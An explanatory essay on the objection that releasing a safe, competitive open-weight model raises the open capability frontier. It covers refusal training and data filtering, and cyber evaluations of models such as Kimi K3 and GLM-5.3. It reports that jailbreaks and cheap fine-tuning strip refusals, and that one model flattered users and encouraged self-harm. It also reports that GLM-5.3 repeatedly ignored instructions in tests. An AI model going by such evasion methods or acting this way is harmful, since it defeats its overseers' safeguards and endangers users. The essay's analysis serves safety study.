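# The objection that releasing competitive safe open models advances the open frontier

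## Open weights, safeguards and the plan to displace less safe models

An AI developer that releases a safe and highly capable model for anyone to download may hope that people will use it instead of less safe ones. The objection is that the release also raises the level of capability available to everyone, including people who will remove the model's safeguards.

The models at issue are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A trained model consists mostly of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights hold what the model learned in training, and training consumes enormous resources, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without having paid to train it.

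The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, run and alter. People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture to an AI safety class at Harvard, reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code. Few well-known models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the standard definition asks for. An outsider needs the data and code to rebuild a model from scratch but only the weights to alter it, so the risk arguments concern weights. Some developers attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but they can do little to enforce it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models even though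 the licence terms prohibited this.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that keeps its weights private sells access to the model as a service. The model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can see how people use it and act on what it sees. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay in favour of openness, concedes that this control lets the developer watch for malicious use, prevent users from retraining the model to unlock dangerous abilities, and suspend people who should not have access. Once the weights are public, a user can run the model on a private machine without anyone else knowing.

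Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. A developer can release a better version and stop distributing the old one, but copies already in circulation keep working. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a closed model in ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released that August, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

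The third change is that users can modify the model. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on a much smaller set of new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical records, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* concludes that no developer can permanently align an open model, because anybody can download one trained not to hack and retrain it to hack.

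### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Developers limit misuse in two places. One is the model itself, and safeguards built into it are included in every copy. According to *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI filtered some harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics out of the training data for gpt-oss. It then trained the model to refuse unsafe requests and to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document the model reads.

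Other safeguards run on the provider's computers, around the model, and include filters that screen requests and answers, identity checks, monitoring of accounts for patterns of abuse, and bans. A developer can publish a filter alongside open weights. Casper and colleagues think this worthwhile, but add that a user can switch the filter off with no effort. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI told businesses that they might need to add their own protections to match those in its hosted products. A bank that runs gpt-oss for its customers has good reason to add them, but a fraudster has no reason to, which leaves only the safeguards trained into the weights. Removing trained refusals produces a stripped model, and for current models this takes little skill or money.

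The word "safe," applied to an open-weight model, describes the model only as the developer released it and only while the user leaves it unmodified.

### The open frontier and the closed frontier

The closed frontier is the highest capability of any model at a given date, usually one that its developer offers only as a service. The open frontier is the highest capability of any open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the two as of 3 December 2026, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models with 337, a score that a closed model had first reached about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model was Amazon Ergo, then two days old, with 323.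 Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private, so the true closed frontier may be further ahead.

A model can count towards the open frontier only once its weights are released. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November. The model was closed for the twelve days in between. Even with the weights available, few people can run a model this large themselves. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026), gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times that of gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single data-centre processor, so most individuals who want to use Kimi will have to rent machines or go through a company that hosts it.

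A model's rank depends on how it is measured. 凤凰网 reported that the same Kimi model came first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how they perform in long tasks set by real users. More important for the objection, a model can lead in general ability without leading in a dangerous specialty. OpenAI relied on this distinction in 2025. It promoted gpt-oss as pushing forward the frontier of open reasoning models, but concluded that the release would not significantly advance the *biological* capabilities found in open models. So there are several open frontiers, one overall and one for each field such as biology or cyberattack, and a release may advance some but not others.

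### The displacement plan

The case for a safe, competitive open release begins with people who will use an open-weight model in any case. Some cannot let their data leave the country or the building, some lack the budget for a closed model, and others want to adapt a model to their own work. They choose among models that are free to download, mostly on quality, cost and convenience, so most of them will reject a safe model that performs worse than its rivals.

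This reasoning predates the dispute about open weights. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) considered how unaligned AI systems might outcompete aligned ones, and distinguished between competition on performance, cost and date. A safe system can lose because it performs worse, costs more or arrives later. *Alignment Tax*, a page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes the best case, in which making a system safe doesn't reduce its performance and so nobody has a reason to deploy an unsafe one.

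Under the displacement plan, a developer with good safety methods releases an open-weight model that is both the best available for free and the safest. Users switch to it because it is the best, and most leave its safeguards in place, since someone who wants help with invoices or code gains nothing from removing a refusal to discuss nerve agents. Most everyday use of open models then runs on a model that leaks less private data, is harder for a malicious web page to hijack and handles suicidal users with more care. Displacement can therefore do good even if it doesn't stop determined criminals.

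Displacing less safe models only helps if open models differ in safety as shipped, and there is some evidence that they do. The cloud company Ubicloud averaged each model's results on five benchmarks: refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals), resisting prompt injection, protecting data and keeping to the facts. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 scored 93.8 out of 100 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 93.6, close to the 95.0 of the closed Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 78.9, with its worst result, 59, on prompt injection. This is a vendor's own comparison, one of its test sets had only 25 prompts, and Ubicloud warns buyers not to rely on such benchmarks alone. Still, the spread suggests that the safety gain from displacement depends heavily on which model loses its users. Replacing Kimi K2.6 would have changed little that these tests can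 detect, but replacing DeepSeek V4 Pro would have removed a serious weakness.

The assumption that most users keep the default is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can monitor open models centrally. Altering a model is common. By August 2025, developers had published over 140,000 variants of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers. Most of that work presumably has nothing to do with safeguards, but it can still damage them. Özcan and colleagues report research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for another purpose.

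Proponents expect two further benefits, for which published advocacy is easier to find. The first is that a safe release would set expectations for other developers. OpenAI presented the testing behind gpt-oss as a step towards new safety standards for open-weight models, and said that the model matched its recent closed ones on internal safety benchmarks. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, makes a related argument that leading AI companies in general can reduce risk by working out cheap, practical safety measures that competitors might adopt, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. That argument does not require publishing weights. The early record for open models is also discouraging. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, points out that within weeks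 of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. A few weeks is too short for a fair test, since both companies must have had those models well under way, but OpenAI's example did not oblige them to do the same.

The other expected benefit is research. Outsiders can study the inner workings of a model only if they have its weights, and Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls safe open-weight models "public goods" partly because they let many people work on safety. An open letter from technology companies that Microsoft (2026) published makes a similar argument. OpenAI left the written reasoning of gpt-oss free of direct training pressure so that researchers could practise monitoring it for misbehaviour, and offered a $500,000 prize fund for people who found new safety problems. But a model need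 not be safe to provide this benefit. Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek R1 as their example of a release that made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier, and this did not depend on DeepSeek out-competing anyone on safety. A safer model also lets researchers examine good safety training from the inside.

Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines Lab carried out the plan in full. Thinking Machines Lab says its open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, are not the most capable at the frontier, and it released them after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. OpenAI reasoned similarly about biology. Both companies wanted their models to be good enough to attract users, but neither wanted to be the first to release a model with a dangerous ability. Carrying out the full plan would mean winning most users by releasing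 the best open model, which may well also be the best at dangerous tasks.

### Commercial and national reasons for open models

Many people favour open models for reasons other than this safety argument. Lambert, who has helped to build several such models, lists the motives he encounters as business interest, scientific understanding, fear of concentrated power and a belief in users' freedom. Only scientific understanding bears directly on safety, and people with that motive aim more to gain knowledge than to replace one model with another.

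Moonshot has clear business motives for releasing open models. An analyst interviewed by Scientific American said that the company can keep selling subscriptions and access to its models after others start hosting them, and that wide adoption extends its influence even though it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself. American export controls on advanced chips make that strategy more attractive. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi, whose academic research relies on open models, observes that the chip maker Nvidia also stands to gain when many firms train and run models and none is strong enough to do without Nvidia.

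The national case looks more like the displacement plan because it also aims to win users away from rival open models, but it distinguishes those models by country of origin. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) argued that the country whose models are most widely adopted shapes the standards that others follow, and offered gpt-oss as a way to keep other countries building on American technology. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* also calls for open American alternatives to Chinese models. An American model could succeed on those terms with weaker safeguards than the Chinese model it replaced. In the Ubicloud comparison, the weakest model and the strongest open one both came from China. The Chinese Kimi K2.6 and the American Nemotron 3 Ultra finished within a quarter of a point of each other, so moving users from Kimi to Nemotron might serve American policy but would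 have made them no safer on those tests.

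## The objection, premise by premise

A developer can carry out the displacement plan only with a model that people want to use, and the objection starts from that requirement. It runs in five steps:

1. To displace rivals, a model must match or beat the best open alternative on what users want.
2. Releasing such a model raises the open frontier.
3. Anyone can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights.
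4. Earlier free access to the capability causes harm.
5. The people who strip models are not the users whom displacement reaches.

If all five premises are true, the release gives a stronger model to people who misuse AI, while the safety gains go to other people. The argument does not prove that the release does more harm than good, because the gains to ordinary users could outweigh the harm from the extra misuse.

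### Where the premises come from

The numbered argument is a reconstruction from claims that different people have made for different purposes. The claims about safeguards and harm are the oldest. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that for some highly capable models the dangers of publishing the weights could outweigh the benefits. They relied on the third premise, and the harms they considered included help with biological and chemical weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

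Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised the same concerns in a July 2026 statement of the company's position, which also contains the core of the fifth premise. American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei replied that a ban would do nothing to prevent cyber or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Displacement has the same limitation, because it also works by changing which models law-abiding organisations use.

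OpenAI has used the second premise as a release test. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could and compared the result with open models already available for download. OpenAI based its conclusion about biology on that comparison, which also contributed to its decision to release the model. A large lead over those models would have counted against release.

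### How good a model must be to displace others

*Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) offers some support for the first premise, which is a claim about the market. Only four companies compete seriously in closed models. Many more publish open models, but the most successful ones get nearly all the use, and the chance that anyone will try a typical new one falls month by month. In such a market, a safe model that comes third may attract almost no users.

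Lambert also reports that many users set up an open model once, find it good enough and never replace it. This protects an unsafe model already in use even from better competitors. A company whose DeepSeek assistant has worked since the spring is unlikely to replace it just because a safer model scores two points higher on a benchmark. At any moment, a new model can probably win over only users who are starting new projects or whose current model isn't working well, so even a release that beats every rival would displace those rivals gradually.

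### From winning users to raising the frontier

The second premise does not follow from the first as worded. A model that only *matches* the best open alternative does not advance the open frontier. Users and attackers may also want different abilities. For example, a model that is unusually good at summarising contracts is of little help to someone attacking a power company. The objector must therefore add that matching the best open alternative attracts too few users, and that the abilities which attract users come with dangerous ones.

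Lambert's account of the market makes the first addition plausible, and there is also evidence for the second. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that the skills in biology, chemistry and coding that make frontier models valuable also seem to make them dangerous in the wrong hands. For example, when Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on hacking exercises, it improved only slightly, and most of its remaining failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Developers of coding assistants want to fix the same faults for their paying customers, and doing so would presumably make a model better at hacking too.

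The displacement plan therefore faces a dilemma. Few people will switch to a model below the open frontier, though releasing one gives attackers nothing new. A model above the frontier will win more users, but it also offers attackers more than they could get before. To avoid both problems, a developer needs a model that is clearly more attractive to ordinary users than existing open models but no more useful to attackers.

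### Competing on something other than capability

A safe open model could compete on price, speed or size instead of capability. The news site Semafor notes that open models tend to work well for simpler, high-volume tasks where speed matters more than quality. Lambert sees a large unmet demand for small, fast and cheap models that specialise in repetitive work, and has heard requests for them from several companies that build AI agents. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will take a growing share of such work. A firm that processes a million invoices a month doesn't need the most capable model, but it has reason to care about prompt injection because the invoices come from strangers. A cheap model that resists such attacks could therefore bring a real gain in safety without leading on capability.

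A safer model could also compete on licence terms. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, under a licence with commercial obligations that open-weight models traditionally lack, including terms for companies that sell access to the model as a service. A safer rival with a simpler licence might win over some of those companies, which would then offer it to their own customers. The simpler licence wouldn't help criminals, who already ignore licence terms, but it would attract only users who find Moonshot's terms inconvenient.

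Trust also matters to some buyers. Lambert, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that people vastly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models come from China. Part of the concern is that when a model's training data is secret, outsiders cannot rule out hidden flaws in the code it writes. Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project* adds that a Western company cannot remove this doubt by fine-tuning a Chinese model. A reader's comment on Interconnects proposes that American laboratories earn developers' trust through their models' safety features, where DeepSeek performs poorly. This proposal is close to the displacement plan.

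A trusted model may displace fewer unsafe models than this suggests. Companies that refuse to use Chinese models aren't running DeepSeek, so a trusted American model would replace the older Western models or closed services they use now. Lambert himself proposed building a fully open model at the scale of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 within two years, which implies that a trusted model still has to be capable.

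A developer could also serve a language that the leading models handle badly. Lambert expects governments to base national AI programmes on open models, so they would be natural customers. Speakers of that language would get a safer model, and attackers who already work in English or Chinese would gain little. But the safer model would displace others in only one language community at a time.

Some attractions that advocates emphasise do not help here. The technology companies' open letter of July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, praises open models for letting customers control their own data and avoid dependence on a single provider. Those are good reasons to prefer an open model to a closed one, but unsafe open models offer the same benefits. Safety measures can also make a model less attractive. Casper and colleagues warn that techniques for making open models safe will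 differ in how competitive they are. A developer whose technique slows the model down or blocks legitimate work will need a larger advantage elsewhere.

### Four possible releases

The objection's strength depends on the model. The premises about removing safeguards and about who removes them apply to any open-weight release, so the table covers only the other three.

| Release | Can it displace rivals? (premise 1) | Does it raise the open frontier? (premise 2) | Does earlier access cause harm? (premise 4) |
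|---|---|---|---|
| Below the open leader | Only in niches | No | Little or none |
| Equal to the leader but cheaper | Yes, where cost matters | No, but the same capability costs less | Some, where cost was limiting misuse |
| Ahead everywhere | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the new capability is dangerous |
| Ahead in general, behind in cyber and biology | Yes | Overall, but not in the dangerous fields | Little, unless attackers can restore what is missing |

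The objection fails for a model below the open leader because the second premise is false. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats a model's net added risk as minimal if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain. The displacement plan also mostly fails for such a model, except in niches where users choose on price, licence or trust. A developer would still have to test each dangerous skill separately, because a model can lead in one without leading in general. Wallace and colleagues found that another open model performed at or near the level of the released gpt-oss on most biology tests, but gpt-oss did significantly better than its open rivals on questions about what had gone wrong in real laboratory procedures.

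**A model that equals the leader but is cheaper** could win many users without raising the highest capability that anyone can download. It can still increase misuse, but only by attackers whom cost was holding back. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they compared models on test scores alone and left out differences such as how easy a model is to run or fine-tune. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking problems. They thought this many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws in private, but would probably deter one trying to stay hidden on a live system. If each attempt cost half as much, the attacker working in private could make twice as many for the same money.

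It is also hard to establish that two models are equal. Some of the tests that Wallace and colleagues used had margins of error several percentage points wide. A series of releases could raise the open frontier a long way even if each one appears level with the last. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider the absolute level of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases in marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond existing models and technologies, can add up over time.

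**A model ahead everywhere.** All five premises can hold for the release of such a model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, is an example of such an advance. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked it third among all models in peak performance, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, TechInformed reported. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described this as a new high for open-weight models.

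UK AISI and CAISI, the government institutes that ran the test, instead emphasised that K3 was significantly below the most recent frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On 41 tasks involving the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, while the strongest closed models succeeded on 20 on average. This gap matters for the premise about how much harm follows, because defenders may already have used the stronger models to find and fix flaws. The second premise requires a comparison with other open models, because those are what an attacker could otherwise have downloaded and stripped of safeguards. By that measure K3 was an advance, though a modest one on a single test.

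K3 was not an attempt at a safe release, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks during the evaluation. Even if Moonshot had trained it to refuse every such request, an attacker who removed those refusals would have had much the same model.

If a developer could build a model that was ahead in general ability but behind in cyber and biology, the objection would lose most of its force. Users would switch to it for its general ability, and attackers would already have something better for their purposes. Moonshot tried to do roughly this for hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company found the model's skill at exploiting flaws rose steadily as its later training scaled up, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement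 learning, the stage in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving a score. It removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the removal of hacking skills solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version 81 per cent, and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash 85.7 per cent. On these figures, the removal determined whether Kimi advanced the open frontier in hacking, because the uncut version would have led DeepSeek's model by about five points and the released version trailed it by about five. The released version remained competitive at ordinary programming, scoring 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents against 66.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. A developer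 can therefore lead open models overall while trailing in hacking, at least narrowly.

That outcome depended on DeepSeek, because the previous Kimi model had scored only 33.3 per cent on the same test. If no rival had published anything stronger in the meantime, the 81 per cent model would have been a large advance despite the removal. Moonshot instead justified the release by pointing out that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. As with K3, this comparison is better evidence of how prepared defenders might be than of what attackers could already download.

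Withholding biology skills from a model may be harder. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut, so halving those datasets had no substantial effect on the capability. More thorough removal might work better, but its value also depends on whether an attacker can train the missing skill back into the model.

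### Two other objections to open release

Some people oppose open release at any level of capability, which would rule out all four of these models. *Thoughts on open source AI* attributes a vague version of this view to many people concerned about AI safety. It calls the view naive if taken literally, because a model that is dangerous to release today may be harmless in a distant future with far more advanced AI. Few organisations campaign for this position, and Astral Codex Ten found that most AI safety groups have stayed quietly neutral on open weights. The critics who supply parts of the five-step argument accept some releases. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and Seger and colleagues limited their case to highly capable models and to the period before society is ready for them.

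A more common position sets a threshold of danger above which developers should keep the weights private. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, sets it high, at roughly the point where models can significantly speed up AI research or can copy themselves and survive without human help. The five-step objection depends instead on how much a release adds to what is already openly available. The two approaches therefore differ once the open frontier is itself dangerous, because another model at the same level would be over the threshold but would add little, so the five-step objection would hardly apply to it. If a model were far ahead of every open rival but still harmless, the fourth premise would be false and both approaches would permit the release.

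A separate objection is that open releases speed up closed frontier development by showing the leading laboratories how to build stronger models. Greenblatt thinks a release is harmful when it reveals major technical advances that the most relevant competitors do not yet know, but adds that most AI companies leak so much that this is rarely decisive. The worry used to be greater. According to Astral Codex Ten, some people objected to OpenAI's original 2016 plan to publish its work because they expected advanced AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and let anyone with a copy become a frontier laboratory. They did not anticipate how much computing power training would require, and most people who download a model today can use it but cannot build a better one.

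This objection can apply where the five-step one does not, and vice versa. A mediocre model built with an important new training method could help the leading laboratories without giving attackers anything they lacked. A company could also release the strongest open model using well-known methods and a great deal of computing power. Its competitors would learn little, but anyone who wanted to remove the model's safeguards would have a stronger model to work with.

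## What is left of safety when anyone can alter the weights

Refusal training teaches a model to recognise a harmful request and decline it. The knowledge and skill needed to comply stay in the weights, so someone who holds a copy can undo the refusals and keep everything else. The objection's third premise is that anyone can do this and that the developer cannot take the weights back, and the evidence supports it for trained refusals.

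People already alter open models in this way on a large scale. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and to others trained for malicious tasks. Modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Users find jailbreaks for closed models too, and in several of the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers undid a model's safety training through a service that lets customers fine-tune it. But the company running such a service can still intervene.

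### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a useful test case because its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), knew it was dangerous and tried to prepare. Axios (2026), in an article on GLM-5.3's hacking skills, reports that Z.ai had deliberately improved the model's ability to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. When the company announced the model in August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and gave access only to selected security partners. Casper and colleagues recommend research on such staged releases, which give a developer time to notice unexpected uses and adjust safeguards before the weights become public.

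About a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and offered only to trusted defenders because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks without help.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete, working attack from known flaws in Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which was also run on Kimi K3. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410, a difference small enough to be chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of how an open-source program runs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent and Mythos Preview on 6 per cent. Both scores are low, but GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 had scored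 zero.

Anthropic's researchers also used the model as an attacker might. One of them set GLM-5.3 to work on a copy of a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits. That took twenty minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

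GLM-5.3 refuses if someone asks it outright to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues tried three simple ways around this in a simulated setting, with 50 runs of each variant, and succeeded 64, 92 and 100 per cent of the time. None of the techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards in place, for two reasons. The 64 per cent technique needs no special access, and Claude refused when the researchers tried it. The other two need a degree of control over the model that Anthropic doesn't give its customers. A developer could probably have lowered the 64 per cent success rate with better refusal training, but this would have had much less effect on the 100 per cent rate, which came from altering the weights.

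Vonk reports that Anthropic's team used about 2,200 hours of processor time, worth roughly $4,400, to alter the weights. The team estimated that people who had done it before would need about $1,200. The altered model refused between 2 and 12 per cent of clearly harmful requests, where the original had refused more than 90 per cent, and it did no worse on science questions. Few attackers need to spend even $1,200, because they can download a copy that someone else has modified. Such copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

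### How far to trust those results

Anthropic earns its money from closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk, who generally argues for running models on one's own machine, notes that readers who take the study as proof that closed models are better are accepting the reasoning of a company that profits from that conclusion. Anthropic has faced this charge before, and in its July statement on open weights, Amodei denied ever having advocated a ban on them and called instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

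The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has no model to sell, published its assessment twelve days before Anthropic's. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but placed it clearly behind the best American models. The two sets of results, as Vonk reports them, look very different at first.

| Tester and test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
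|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic, control of open-source programs | 4% | 6% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| CAISI, ExploitBench | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| CAISI, ExploitGym | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) |

CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits and included every attempt. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with its own model from the spring, while CAISI compared it with the best American score available in September. The results are compatible, because an open model can match the first and still be far behind the second. Anthropic's choice makes the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it was.

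A third tester, the security research firm Irregular, also found an advance. It had GLM-5.3 attempt thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. That was the firm's best result for any openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

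Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about what it emphasizes, but not to discard its measurements. For example, Anthropic describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards", while Vonk points out that the study leaves out the two weeks Z.ai spent on safety work. Both accounts can be true, because any refusals Z.ai added in that time turned out to be removable.

Fasano and colleagues conclude that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but acknowledge that the same abilities can help people secure their own systems. Trusted defenders used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which suggests how large that help can be. A small security team that no closed laboratory has vetted could use GLM-5.3 for similar work. Refusals that block an attacker's request for an exploit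 will often block that team's requests too, so some people who remove a model's refusals have good reasons.

### What still stands in an attacker's way

Even with its safeguards stripped, GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, which most attackers would have to rent. A company that hosts the model for others can screen their requests much as a closed developer does, but someone who rents processors and loads the weights onto them avoids that screening. Vonk says the barrier has fallen from getting into an access programme for vetted defenders to paying for rented hardware.

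Refusals also stop people who never try to get around them, including the curious and the impulsive. How many they stop depends on what the developer trained the model to refuse. CAISI (2026) found that the safeguards of the earlier GLM-5.2 allowed it to help with exploits, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. An attacker using that model had little need to remove its safeguards. A developer pursuing the displacement plan would presumably set stricter defaults. These would make casual misuse harder with the unaltered model, but they would not affect anyone willing to download a modified copy.

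### Leaving the dangerous ability out

A developer can answer the third premise by training a model that has little dangerous knowledge. If the model never learned how to make a pathogen more transmissible, someone who removes its refusals still won't get the answer from it. An attacker would have to teach it, which takes more data, skill and computing than removing its refusals.

The most direct method is to filter the training data. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn to predict trillions of words of text. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, so filtering has to happen before or during this stage.

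O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of about 7 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had filtered text relevant to biological weapons. A quick check cleared most documents, and only the suspicious remainder went through a more careful one. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

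The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did no worse on unrelated ones. To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on biothreat-related text. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Earlier methods, which developers apply after pretraining, had typically failed within a few dozen or a few hundred steps.

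That is a large improvement on refusals, but an attacker could still afford the retraining, since running 300 million tokens through a model of that size costs a few hundred dollars at most. The researchers also used test questions about knowledge as a proxy for dangerous ability, and someone who can answer them may still be unable to make a weapon. It is therefore hard to say how much real danger the filter removed, or how much an attacker would bring back by restoring the model's test scores.

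O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model, which lacked dangerous knowledge in its weights, could still use such information when it was placed in the prompt or retrieved by a search tool. This limitation matters more now that models are better at searching and at working through long documents. An attacker who has the right papers may need only a model that can understand them. Filtering helps more against someone who doesn't know which papers to look for.

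The filter also removed many harmless documents. A developer who releases such a model may lose users in medicine and biology, but accountants and programmers would hardly notice the difference. This suits the displacement plan, which depends more on large numbers of ordinary users than on virologists. But the developer must commit to filtering early and, as Casper and colleagues observe, may learn only at the end of a long and expensive training run that the filter didn't work. It may then have to start again.

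OpenAI found that halving several biology datasets made no substantial difference to gpt-oss's biology scores, which is a reason for caution about filtering. Casper and colleagues take the conflicting results to mean that filtering can work but may be sensitive to how a developer does it. They also note that developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to do it, so outsiders can't easily tell thorough filtering from superficial filtering. In the studies they review, filtering out a whole field of science or engineering made a lasting difference, but filtering out niche scientific topics or examples of bad behaviour, such as toxic language, did not.

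One explanation for the failures is that models can piece knowledge together. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which language models inferred facts that no single training document contained. A filter that removes the twenty most alarming papers on a virus, but keeps the textbooks and related research, may therefore leave the model with most of the ability.

### Modular training

A filtered model is worse for everyone, including vaccine researchers with a legitimate need for the missing knowledge. Modular training is meant to avoid this. The developer trains the model so that dangerous material changes mainly one designated part of the network. After that single training run, the developer can delete the part before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers.

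In his July statement, Amodei named research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as one of the promising ways to make open models safer.

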